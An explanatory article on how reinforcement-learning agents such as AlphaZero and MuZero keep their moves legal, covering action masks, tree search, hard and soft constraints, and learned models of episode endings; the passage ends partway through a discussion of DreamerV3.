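# Enforcing Legal Moves and Hard Constraints When an AI System Learns the Rules of Its Environment

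## What a rules engine gives a planning system

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward which actions to take in an environment such as a board game, a factory or an aircraft. Some agents also plan, which means they compute where several courses of action would lead before they act. This requires a model that predicts what follows from an action. Programmers can supply one in the form of a rules engine, a program that gives the exact legal actions in any state, the state each one leads to, and whether the episode has ended. Without a rules engine, the agent has to learn a model, usually a neural network, from its own experience.

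In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level. AlphaZero planned with a rules engine. Its 2019 successor, MuZero, matched its performance while planning with a learned model. But a learned model can be wrong about the rules, and then planning alone does not prevent impossible or dangerous actions. Engineers have several ways to enforce these limits every time, each replacing something that AlphaZero's rules engine provided automatically.

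### States, actions and endings in a small game

In noughts and crosses, for example, the squares can be numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. A state is everything that affects what can happen next, which here means the marks on the board and whose turn it is. An action is a choice of square. The transition function turns a state and an action into the next state. The reward is 0 on every move except the last, which gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A board with three in a row or no empty square is a terminal state, which ends the episode (one game from start to finish).

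Suppose crosses are on 1 and 2, noughts are on 3 and 5, and Cross is to move. The legal actions are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Nought threatens to complete the diagonal 3-5-7, so Cross must play 7 or lose on Nought's next move.

The standard formalism for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) defines it as a tuple $(S, A, P, \rho_0, r, \gamma, T)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $P$ is the probability of each next state given a state and an action, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $r$ is the reward function, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards, and $T$ is the maximum episode length. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent tries to find the policy that maximizes the expected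 discounted sum of rewards.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include any history the rules depend on. In chess, the state needs more than the positions of the pieces. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) also gave AlphaZero's network the castling rights, the repetition count and the number of moves without progress, since a third repetition or fifty moves without progress draws the game.

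The tuple has one action set for all states, although the legal actions change from state to state. In practice, illegal actions arise because a neural network has a fixed number of outputs, so its designers give it one for every action that could be legal in any state. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs for moves (8 × 8 starting squares times 73 kinds of move), but a typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so more than 99% of those outputs represent illegal moves. The video game Dota 2 has an even larger action space, which Huang and Ontañón put at 1,837,080 actions.

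### Tree search in four steps

Exhaustive lookahead is practical for noughts and crosses but for few other games that people play. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that a game lasts about 150 moves. Monte Carlo tree search examines only a small, well-chosen part of the tree. Each node represents a state, and the root represents the actual current state. Each edge represents an action and stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability the policy network assigned to the action before the search examined it. The search repeats four steps.

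1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows at every node the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + u(s,a)$, where

$$u(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The bonus $u$ favours actions with a high prior and few visits. In the position above, let $c = 1$ and suppose nine simulations have passed through the root. Square 4, with prior 0.4, five visits and mean value −0.5, scores −0.5 + 0.4 × 3/6 = −0.3. Square 7, with prior 0.3, two visits and mean value 0, scores 0.3, so the tenth simulation goes there.

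2. **Expansion.** When the path leaves the known part of the tree, the search adds the new state as a node, with one edge for each legal action and a prior on each edge.

3. **Evaluation.** The search estimates how the game will end from the new state. AlphaGo mixed the output of a value network with the result of a rollout, a fast game played to its end from that point. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the rollouts, and a single network call supplied both the priors and the value.

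4. **Backup.** The search carries the estimate back along the path, adds one to each visit count and updates each $Q$ to the mean of all evaluations beneath it, counted from the point of view of the player to move.

AlphaZero ran 800 search simulations for each move in training, and in match play it chose the root move with the most visits. The network supplies the priors and values, while the rules engine determines which edges exist, which state each one leads to, and whether the game has ended there.

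### The action mask

A policy network produces an unbounded score for each action, its logit $z_a$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each $\exp(z_a)$ by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, as *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) notes, so every action has a positive probability. Training can lower an illegal move's probability to one in a million but not to zero, and an agent that draws a million actions from such a policy has about a 63% chance of making that move at least once.

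An action mask closes the gap. Write $A(s)$ for the set of legal actions in state $s$. The masked policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\exp(z_a)}{\sum_{b \in A(s)} \exp(z_b)} & \text{if } a \in A(s),\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Masking removes an illegal action without changing how the network ranks the legal ones. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions whose logits all equal 1, so each has probability 0.25. If the third is illegal, the probabilities after masking are 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The ranking is easier to see when the probabilities differ. If they are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first action is illegal, dividing the others by 0.6 gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, so the second action is still three times as likely as the fourth.

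Most code replaces the illegal logits with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before an ordinary softmax. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) describes the same method for assigning jobs to machines. Huang and Ontañón call the resulting probabilities of illegal actions "virtually zero", though a computer rounds them to zero as long as some legal action remains. If none remains, all the logits are equally low and the softmax spreads the probability evenly over illegal actions, so programmers have to catch that case separately.

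Some functions output exact zeros without a mask. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) proposes one that projects the scores onto the nearest probability vector. But it gives zeros to moves with low scores, so an illegal move with a high score still gets a positive probability. A mask excludes illegal moves whatever their scores because it uses the list $A(s)$, which comes from outside the network. This guarantee holds only if the list is correct.

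In tree search, a zero prior may not exclude a move. It removes the move's exploration bonus, but an unvisited edge starts with $Q = 0$. In a losing position, where the other moves might have values such as −0.3, the selection rule could therefore choose the move with zero prior. AlphaGo's search avoided this by creating edges only for legal actions.

Masking also changes what the network learns. In the four-action example, Huang and Ontañón show that the gradient, the direction in which training moves the logits, is exactly zero for the illegal action, so the network gets no signal about it and has no need to learn the rule. They also trained masked agents to harvest resources in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game, then removed the mask. On the largest map, the average return fell from 40 to about 17, and about 150 actions per episode, out of at most 200, selected a unit that was not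 there to command. *Neural Networks for Chess (2022)* describes a different setup, in which the training targets give illegal moves zero probability and the network learns to avoid them. Whether a masked network learns the rules therefore depends on whether the training loss affects its outputs for illegal moves.

### Three uses of the rules in AlphaZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero. Its Appendix A lists three things AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine: state transitions, the actions available at each node, and the end of the episode.

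A rules engine computes transitions exactly, so a position twenty moves deep in the search tree is as accurate as the root. The network may misjudge the position, but those moves do lead to it. A learned model predicts each state from the one before it, so an early error can make all the states below it wrong.

The legal actions masked the network's prior at every node of the tree, whereas MuZero masks it only at the root. This matters because most of a search happens away from the root. In the noughts-and-crosses position, the five legal replies lead to four legal answers each, and a mistake about any of those twenty answers would affect the choice of the first move.

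At a terminal state, AlphaZero stopped searching and used the simulator's final value instead of the network's estimate. If Cross plays 4 and Nought plays 7, the engine returns a loss for Cross, whatever the network would have predicted. This helped a great deal early in training, because AlphaZero began with random parameters and its first value estimates were noise. Only the values at finished games were reliable. The simulator's scoring also supplied the outcomes used to train the value network.

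A rules engine is "exact" in the sense that it applies exactly the rules its programmers wrote, which may differ from those of the game. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues cut off chess and shogi games above a maximum length and scored them as draws, though neither game has such a rule. Such choices are minor for a board game. In other domains, it may not be possible to write an engine at all. In *MuZero*, DeepMind's own account, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) explain that they learn a model because real-world problems are hard to distil into simple rules.

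### Hard constraints and soft ones

Legality in chess is a hard constraint, a condition that must hold on every run. A soft constraint allows breaches but penalizes them or limits their average. If $c(s,a)$ measures the breach, with $c \le 0$ meaning none, the hard version requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$ of every episode. A common soft version assigns each breach a non-negative cost and requires only that the expected total not exceed a limit. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the soft constraint. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) makes the same distinction between bounds on expected cumulative cost and constraints that apply at each step.

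Huang and Ontañón compared penalising invalid actions with masking them on one μRTS task. The penalties were 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the mask ruled out invalid choices of unit and target. On the 4 × 4 map, a penalty of 0.01 did as well as the mask, with an average return of 40. On the 10 × 10 map and the two larger ones, the mask still reached 40, while no penalty setting achieved an average return above 1. With the harshest penalty on the smallest map, the agents stopped making invalid choices but also harvested nothing. These are averages over four random seeds on a simple task, and the mask was incomplete (an agent could still pick wrong parameters for an action), but the gap is far too wide to blame on noise. A random choice of unit is valid one time in eight on the smallest map and about one time in 290 on the largest, so a penalised agent there learns a lot about what fails before it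 receives any reward.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as collisions or breaches of voltage limits in a power grid, because they require an accurate model and reduce performance somewhat. Soft constraints suit preferences, recoverable errors and exploration in simulation.

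### Refused actions and forbidden actions

A chess server will not let a player move a rook diagonally, and μRTS discards orders that its rules do not allow. Such actions are illegal, meaning that the environment rejects them and they do not affect its state. A forbidden action is one that the agent is not supposed to take but that the environment will still carry out. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of video-game tasks for safe reinforcement learning, has a level with lava. In its soft setting, an agent can cross the lava and lose health; in its hard setting, any contact ends the episode. "Hard" describes how bad the consequence is, and the agent can still step on the lava.

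A mask can block both illegal and forbidden actions. The environment's rules already determine which actions are illegal, and the system learns part of that list each time an action is rejected. To block forbidden actions, someone has to state the condition that must hold, and the system then has to predict which actions would break it.

Predicting one step ahead may not be enough. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) separates soft limits on altitude, speed and flight-path angle from hard limits whose breach means physical failure. An aircraft can be within every hard limit and still have no action that will keep it there. The method therefore restricts the agent to actions that avoid such states. This is the idea behind a shield, a component outside the policy that blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

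### False permission and false prohibition

A system that learns its rules can mistakenly allow an action that the true rules forbid (a false permission) or block one that they allow (a false prohibition).

In the earlier position, with crosses on 1 and 2 and noughts on 3 and 5, a learned rule might wrongly let Cross play on the occupied square 3. If this happens at the root, the game rejects the move, and Cross wastes a turn or forfeits. Inside the search, nothing rejects it. The model may predict a completed top row, worth +1, and the backup step passes that false win to every move leading towards it. Such errors do more harm than their frequency suggests, because search favours high values and so keeps revisiting the branches where a mistake has inflated them. When an action is forbidden and not merely illegal, wrongly permitting it at the root can cause the accident the rule was meant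 to prevent.

Now suppose the learned rule blocks square 7. Cross has lost, since 7 was the only defence. A false prohibition is dangerous when it blocks the only safe action, although such errors usually seem cautious and often only reduce performance. False prohibitions are also harder to find than false permissions. An agent that acts on a false permission gets a refusal or a bad outcome, which is evidence that the rule is wrong, but it never takes a prohibited action and so collects no such evidence.

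False prohibitions can arise even when a system isn't meant to learn a legality rule. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) analyses agents that train without a mask. When an action is invalid in the states an agent visits, training lowers its probability there. Because the network shares features across states, the same updates also suppress the action exponentially in unvisited states where it may be valid. Softmax keeps the probability above zero, but the agent may train for a very long time without sampling the action in a state where doing so would correct the suppression.

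## How MuZero keeps its moves legal without rules inside the search

Before each move, MuZero gets the list of legal actions from the real game and uses it to mask illegal moves at the root of its search. Below the root it has no such list, and the network's prior determines which moves the search explores, so training has to make that prior small for illegal moves. This was enough for superhuman play, but the search can still enter positions that no real game could reach.

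### Three learned functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero's learned model from three functions and trained them together. The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state, an array of numbers with no fixed meaning of its own. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a hypothetical action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function $f$ computes a policy and a value from a latent state. With $\theta$ standing for all the network parameters,

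$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k).$$

The superscript counts imagined steps, so $s^0$ is the root and $s^3$ lies three moves ahead.

In the earlier noughts-and-crosses position, with crosses on 1 and 2 and noughts on 3 and 5, MuZero would compute $s^0$ from the real board. It would then apply the dynamics function $g$ three times to examine the line 7, 4, 6, without reconstructing the board at any step. Given "Cross plays 3", a rules engine would report an error because a nought is already there, but $g$ is a neural network that returns another latent state for any action.

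The designers supplied a little knowledge through the inputs. In chess, the representation function receives the last 100 board positions, rather than the 8 that AlphaZero received, so that the network can predict draws correctly. The encoding of a chess move also marks whether its destination is on the board, because some of the network's move outputs point off the edge. The encoding does not mark subtler illegal moves, such as moving a piece that shields its own king from check.

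### What the training loss contains

MuZero learns from its own stored games. Training picks a position from one of them, computes $s^0$, and applies the dynamics function to the next $K = 5$ actions that the players actually chose. At every step it compares the predictions with the record. The loss, as Schrittwieser and colleagues give it in their supplement, is

$$\ell_t(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}^k_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k_t) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k_t) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

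The policy target $\pi$ is the share of visits that each move received at the root when the agent searched that position. The value target $z$ is the final result in board games. In Atari video games, it is the reward over the next ten steps plus a search estimate of what follows. The reward target $u$ is the reward the agent observed. In board games the reward loss is zero, because the only reward comes at the end and $z$ already contains it. The last term discourages large parameters.

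Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) note in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* that MuZero's dynamics function learns only from errors in predicted rewards, values and policies. In chess, the reward loss is dropped, leaving only the value and policy errors. No term in MuZero's training loss compares the latent state with the true board or scores a prediction of which moves are legal.

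MuZero's model is designed for value equivalence, which means that a sequence of actions from the same real state should earn the same total reward in the model as in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as the reason that the model need not reconstruct observations. The comparison is undefined for an illegal sequence because the real game has no outcome to compare with the model's prediction. A model could therefore be value-equivalent for every line of legal play and still assign any value to a line that starts with an illegal move.

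Training indirectly encourages MuZero to keep track of which moves are legal. The search never visits an occupied square at the root, so if the latent state lost the fact that square 3 is occupied, the network would predict the search's move choices less accurately. How much the network learns about the rules this way depends on where the training loop applies the mask.

### One mask, at the root

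The pseudocode that Schrittwieser and colleagues released with their paper (reposted by the GitHub user ipsec in *MuZero pseudocode*) confirms that the mask applies only at the root. One function expands every node. It takes a list of actions, creates an edge for each, and computes the priors with a softmax over only those actions. For the root, the list is the game's set of legal actions. For every other node, it is the whole action space, which has 362 actions in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi.

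An illegal move therefore has no edge at the root, so the search cannot visit it and exploration noise cannot raise its prior. Because the agent chooses its move from the root's edges, every move MuZero plays is legal, however bad its learned model, provided that the game's list of legal moves is correct. A later program, Stochastic MuZero, extends the method to games of chance such as backgammon. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022), which MuZero's first author posted under that name, also masks illegal actions at the root but not inside the search.

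According to the paper's abstract, MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". The root mask does supply some knowledge of the rules, though much less than a rules engine would. The environment has to list the legal actions only for the current position, not for hypothetical positions many moves ahead. A machine that reports which commands it currently accepts could provide such a list.

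As for the missing masks deeper in the tree, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that MuZero can do without them because the network soon stops predicting actions that never occur in its training games. The pseudocode shows how this comes about. After each search, the program stores the share of root visits for every action in the action space, and stores zero for any action without an edge. The policy loss then compares this record with all the network's outputs, including those for illegal moves. For a softmax policy with the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the logit $z_a$ is

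$$\frac{\partial \ell^p}{\partial z_a} = p_a - \pi_a,$$

and for an illegal move $\pi_a = 0$, which leaves $p_a$. This is always positive, so each training step lowers the move's logit. Huang and Ontañón's masked agents received no gradient on illegal actions because their mask was part of the policy they trained. MuZero applies its mask before the search and computes the loss on the unmasked outputs, so its network does learn to avoid illegal moves. But the pressure is proportional to $p_a$ and fades as the probability falls, so it never brings the probability to exactly zero.

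The mask matters most at the start of training. In the pseudocode, self-play begins with a network that gives every action equal probability, so in chess almost all of the prior at each node below the root would lie on illegal moves. The mask still keeps the games legal from the first move and gives illegal moves zero probability in the policy targets, even while the search below the root is mostly meaningless.

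These targets do not distinguish illegal moves from bad ones. A legal move that the search never visited also has a target of zero, so a low prior may mean that a move is illegal or that it is legal but bad. The targets also cover only positions reached by legal play. No stored game contains Cross playing on square 3 in the position above, so training never applies the dynamics function to that action there and does not constrain the resulting latent state. After a search takes one illegal step, its policy and value estimates are guesses about a situation unlike anything in the training data.

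*Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's systems, states that the model stops using illegal moves after a few training runs. The mask prevents MuZero from playing illegal moves from the first game, but a calculation with the selection rule shows that the claim is too strong for the moves it examines in its search.

### When the search first tries an illegal move

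MuZero's search uses the selection rule given earlier, with the factor $c$ in the exploration bonus set to

$$c = c_1 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + c_2 + 1}{c_2},$$

where $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19652$. Because $c_2$ is so large, $c$ grows slowly, from 1.25 at a new node to about 1.33 after 1,600 visits.

MuZero also rescales $Q$ to lie between 0 and 1. In the pseudocode's settings for board games, a loss becomes 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1, and an unvisited move scores 0, the same as a loss. A move with zero prior therefore no longer looks attractive in a losing position, though a move with a small positive prior still may.

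Suppose a node below the root has one legal action with prior 0.99 and one illegal action with prior 0.01. The search tries the legal action first. After $n$ visits, all to that action, the legal action's bonus is proportional to $0.99\sqrt{n}/(1+n)$ and the illegal action's bonus is proportional to $0.01\sqrt{n}$.

If the legal action's value is 0, only the bonuses determine which action the search picks. The illegal action's bonus is larger once $1 + n$ exceeds 99, so it gets its first visit after about 100 visits to the node. If the legal action's value is 0.5, the illegal action's bonus must also make up that difference, which takes about 1,600 visits. At $n = 1{,}600$, its bonus is 0.01 × 40 × 1.33 = 0.53, equal to the legal action's value of 0.5 plus its bonus of 0.03.

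MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games, so this search would never try the illegal action in a level position but might try it early in a lost one. The result also depends heavily on the prior. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the 1,600 visits to about 100. If the network instead spread a total of 1% evenly over the 4,637 illegal moves of a typical chess position, each would have a prior of about two in a million, and even in a lost position the search would need more than 400,000 visits before trying the first of them. The risk comes from the occasional illegal move that resembles a good one, such as a winning capture by a piece pinned to its king.

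### A legal move chosen for an illegal reason

After the first visit, the value of the illegal move comes from the network, and a high value can draw in many more visits. Take a single-player task in which move A is truly worth 0.2 and move B is worth 0.6. Both are legal. After A, the model allows an illegal follow-up and values it at 0.9. If that follow-up takes 70% of the visits under A, the backup step gives A an average of

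$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69.$$

A now looks better than B, so the agent plays it. The root mask does not remove A, because A is legal. On the next turn the mask removes the follow-up, leaving the agent with a position worth 0.2.

The illegal follow-up can get 70% of the visits without a large prior. If its prior is 0.05 and the legal alternative, worth 0.2, has the rest, the search first tries the follow-up after about 40 visits to the node. It then picks the follow-up every time because its value is 0.9, and by about 130 visits the follow-up has had 70% of them. But the search reaches this node only through move A. With equal priors for A and B at the root, a search of 800 simulations would give A only a little over 40 visits, so the error would hardly appear at that length. It would grow in longer searches, even though more computation usually helps tree search.

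In a two-player game, the error can also make a move look worse than it is. Suppose the model lets the opponent answer B with an illegal checkmate, worth 0 to the agent. If this reply takes 70% of the visits under B, B's average falls to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The agent then prefers A, at 0.2, although B would average 0.6 without the illegal reply.

In each case, the learned model has treated an illegal move as legal inside the search. The game would reject that move if the system tried to play it, but it cannot detect that the imagined move affected the choice of a real one.

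### What MuZero's playing strength shows

Such errors were probably rare or minor, because MuZero played at least as well as AlphaZero, whose search used the exact rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero separately on Go, chess and shogi, each for a million batches of 2,048 samples, and rated it in games against AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move on each side. MuZero equalled AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go, with a somewhat smaller network.

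*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* also varied the thinking time in Go. Searches took about 0.1 seconds in training, while the test gave both programs up to 10 seconds. MuZero kept improving with more time and stayed level with AlphaZero. This is the more informative result because long searches give illegal moves more chances to be explored. Under the selection formula, a node that received all of the roughly 80,000 simulations would try a move with a prior of only 0.0006, even beside a legal move valued at 0.5. Either the trained network's priors for illegal Go moves were mostly smaller than that, or visits to those moves did little damage, but the match results don't show which.

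A record of wins also doesn't show how many illegal moves the search considered. The root mask keeps illegal moves out of the game whatever happens in the tree, so the search may have had no illegal branches or many harmless ones. The record does show that treating illegal moves as legal during search seldom made MuZero lose, in the kinds of position that two very strong programs reach. It could still have caused rare failures, because a rating averages over many games, while a hard constraint has to hold in every game.

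Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the network learns to avoid illegal moves, but they give no figure for how often the search still visits them. Researchers could easily measure this for a board game by running a rules engine alongside the search, without letting the search use it, and counting the visits to illegal moves.

MuZero's Atari results are weaker evidence on this question, because the console accepts all 18 joystick actions at any time, so the root mask removes nothing. They do show that long searches can expose errors in a learned model. The agents trained with 50 simulations per move. When tested with more, their scores rose until about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model was less accurate than the one for Go.

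### Illegal positions in a Gomoku tree

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined MuZero's latent states by adding a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into a board or screen image. They trained it together with MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row, on a 15×15 board) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The models had two or three residual blocks, compared with 16 in the original MuZero, and trained with 16 or 18 simulations per move. The decoder did not weaken them much. In 200 games each of Go and Gomoku, the versions with a decoder rated 89 and 49 Elo points higher, respectively, than those without one.

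When Guei and colleagues ran the dynamics function along the moves of real games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for several steps in Go and Gomoku but were blurred by about step 20. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially small moving objects such as the ball in Pong. The researchers conclude that in board games the dynamics network effectively learns the rules. The test only partly supports this, because all the moves came from real games and were therefore legal. It shows that the network can predict what a legal move does to the board, but it doesn't test whether the network can recognise an illegal one.

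Guei and colleagues' picture of one Gomoku search tree is more useful for that question. Five of its ten nodes are invalid. In one of these, a player has put a stone on an occupied point, and others lie beyond the end of the game. The decoder produced accurate boards for the valid nodes and blurred boards for the invalid ones, which Guei and colleagues take as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with such states. The tree is direct evidence that a trained MuZero search goes through illegal moves. But it is a single tree from near the end of a game, chosen as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how common illegal nodes are in general. The models' training also differed from the original MuZero's in a relevant way, because the decoder's loss required their latent states to hold enough information to redraw the board, which MuZero's own loss does not.

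Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well despite these inaccuracies because the backup step averages value estimates. If the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, their errors cancel as the visits accumulate. In Go, values averaged over 15 or 30 steps had much lower error than single values. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were all in the same direction.

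Averaging reduces errors only when they are not biased in one direction. In the example above, the model overvalues the illegal follow-up every time, so extra visits add to the error.

Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations per search and compared performance in each game with its level at 400 simulations. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. Performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, more sharply than it had for the original Atari agents. Illegal moves cannot explain the decline because these two games accept every action, and Guei and colleagues suspect accumulated value errors. It is somewhat reassuring that play in the board games improved even though the larger search trees contained more invalid nodes.

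### The prior as a soft filter

The model has little or no data on actions the agent rarely takes, and illegal moves are an extreme case of this weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the weakness in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and Breakout. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the real environment gave.

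In experiments by He and colleagues, the predictions for action sequences the agent would usually choose were accurate over one or two steps and got worse over longer ones. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three environments, the error was larger for less likely sequences. None of these environments has illegal actions, so the experiments did not test legality. But the agent has never taken an illegal move, and the trend gives no reason to expect good predictions for one.

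They then replaced the prior with a uniform one, so that it no longer favored any action. For this test they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With MuZero's own prior restored, the search beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than the true dynamics allowed. It did not beat the policy network in Breakout. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues also confirmed that the prior led the search along paths where the model's errors were smaller.

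In MuZero, the prior therefore does more than save time. It also keeps the search close to what the model was trained on, and so away from both illegal moves and unusual legal ones. AlphaZero doesn't need its prior for this, because a search that ignores the prior is slow but still explores a true game tree. This effect of the prior explains how MuZero can work without masks below the root, but it can also keep the search from finding a strong legal move that the agent has never tried.

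The policy can keep the search out of illegal branches only if the search follows the policy's guidance. *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which tests MuZero-like agents with interchangeable parts, points out that this approach does not suit planning methods that don't expand nodes in best-first order. The paper's agent instead predicts the legal actions with a separate output.

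## How a learned model represents the end of an episode

A list of legal moves does not show whether a game is over. If Cross plays 4 in the noughts-and-crosses position above and Nought wins with 7, squares 6, 8 and 9 are still empty, so a rule that only checks for empty squares would let play continue. AlphaZero's rules engine tested separately for the end of the game, where the search stopped and took its value from the result. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero no such test. Its search treats terminal states like any others, so it can continue past the end of the game, and the network still estimates the value there.

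A learned model can miss the end of an episode and keep predicting rewards the agent can no longer earn. It can also predict the end too early and leave out rewards the agent could still earn.

### Training the end as an absorbing state

MuZero's training treats terminal states as absorbing, meaning that every action leads back to the same state with no further reward. In the game that Nought won with 7, suppose training picks the position two moves before the end, with Cross about to play 4. MuZero applies its dynamics function for five steps. The first two steps are the real moves, 4 and 7, and the other three lie beyond the end of the game. The network should predict a win for Nought at each of those three steps. During a search, it should then keep predicting that win whatever moves the search tries next.

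In the usual definition, an absorbing state has a value of zero, because value counts only future reward. That works for Atari, where MuZero predicts rewards separately. But in board games the value stands for the final result, so a value of zero after the game ends would represent a win as a draw.

Training contains few steps past the end of a game. A five-step sequence goes past the end only if it starts within four moves of it, so each game can supply 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 such steps. In a Go game of 150 moves, that is 10 out of 750, or about 1.3%. These steps reach at most four moves past the end, although a search can go much further.

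The network also cannot learn to predict an ending that depends on information missing from its input. The fifty-move draw in chess, for example, requires a hundred single moves, fifty by each side, without a capture or a pawn move. The last eight boards can be identical for a position one move short of this limit and a position far from it, so MuZero takes 100 boards as input. The longer history also covers draws by repetition, because no earlier position can return after a capture or a pawn move. The network receives no new boards during the search, so the latent state has to keep the count.

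### Searching past the end in Gomoku

In the Gomoku tree that Guei and colleagues decoded, the search continues after Black has won, and at one node White also completes five in a row. The predicted value still favoured Black at that node, and it moved closer to a certain win for Black at deeper nodes. A network that had learned only that five white stones in a row mean a white win would have switched its prediction to White.

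To test this on more than one tree, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training. They applied the dynamics function from the first move of each game to 100 steps past the last, and compared the predicted values with the real result. The values stayed accurate for about 10 steps past the end. The test is demanding because Gomoku games usually last 30 to 40 moves, and the latent state had been through the dynamics function that many times before the game ended. The models were trained on five-step sequences, so if Guei and colleagues handled endings as the original MuZero did, the network had learned to keep predicting the result for longer than any training example required.

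Guei and colleagues also counted how many nodes in the search tree lay beyond the end of the game. The share grew in the last few moves and with the size of the search, up to 1,600 simulations. They attribute this to the search having fewer valid moves left to expand, but a shortage of empty points can hardly be the reason, since a 40-move game leaves 185 of the 225 points empty. The way MuZero adds nodes is a more likely cause. When AlphaZero's search returns to a won position, it counts the known result again and adds nothing to the tree. MuZero's search adds a new node on every simulation, so every return to a won position creates another node beyond the end. If 1,440 of 1,600 simulations go through an immediately winning move, 1,439 of them produce positions that cannot exist.

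A long search can also continue past the end of the game to positions where the values are no longer accurate. Guei and colleagues give an average tree depth of about 15 for 400 simulations in Go and Gomoku, so a search that starts one move before the end could continue well over ten steps past it. These errors probably did little harm, since larger searches still improved play, but the 500-game result is an average and could hide individual games where the value flipped soon after the end. The result also comes only from Gomoku, where the ending is visible on the board, and Guei and colleagues report no such test for the Atari games.

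### Predicting continuation as a separate output

Dreamer agents explicitly predict when an episode ends. A Dreamer agent learns a model of its environment and then trains its policy on imagined trajectories, sequences of states and rewards that the model generates. A wrongly predicted ending affects the agent's behaviour through what the policy learns, because the agent does not search before it acts.

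Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. Its model includes a continue predictor, a small network that estimates a flag $c_t$, equal to 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it has ended. The loss for this output is

$$-\ln p_\phi(c_t \mid z_t, h_t),$$

where $h_t$ summarises the past, $z_t$ represents the current input and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters. This is the binary cross-entropy loss, as *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) notes. If the predicted probability of continuing is 0.99, the loss is 0.01 when the episode does continue and 4.6 when it ends.

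The flag then enters the return, the estimate of total reward on which the agent trains:

$$G_t = r_t + c_t\,\gamma\,\big[\lambda\,G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t\big].$$

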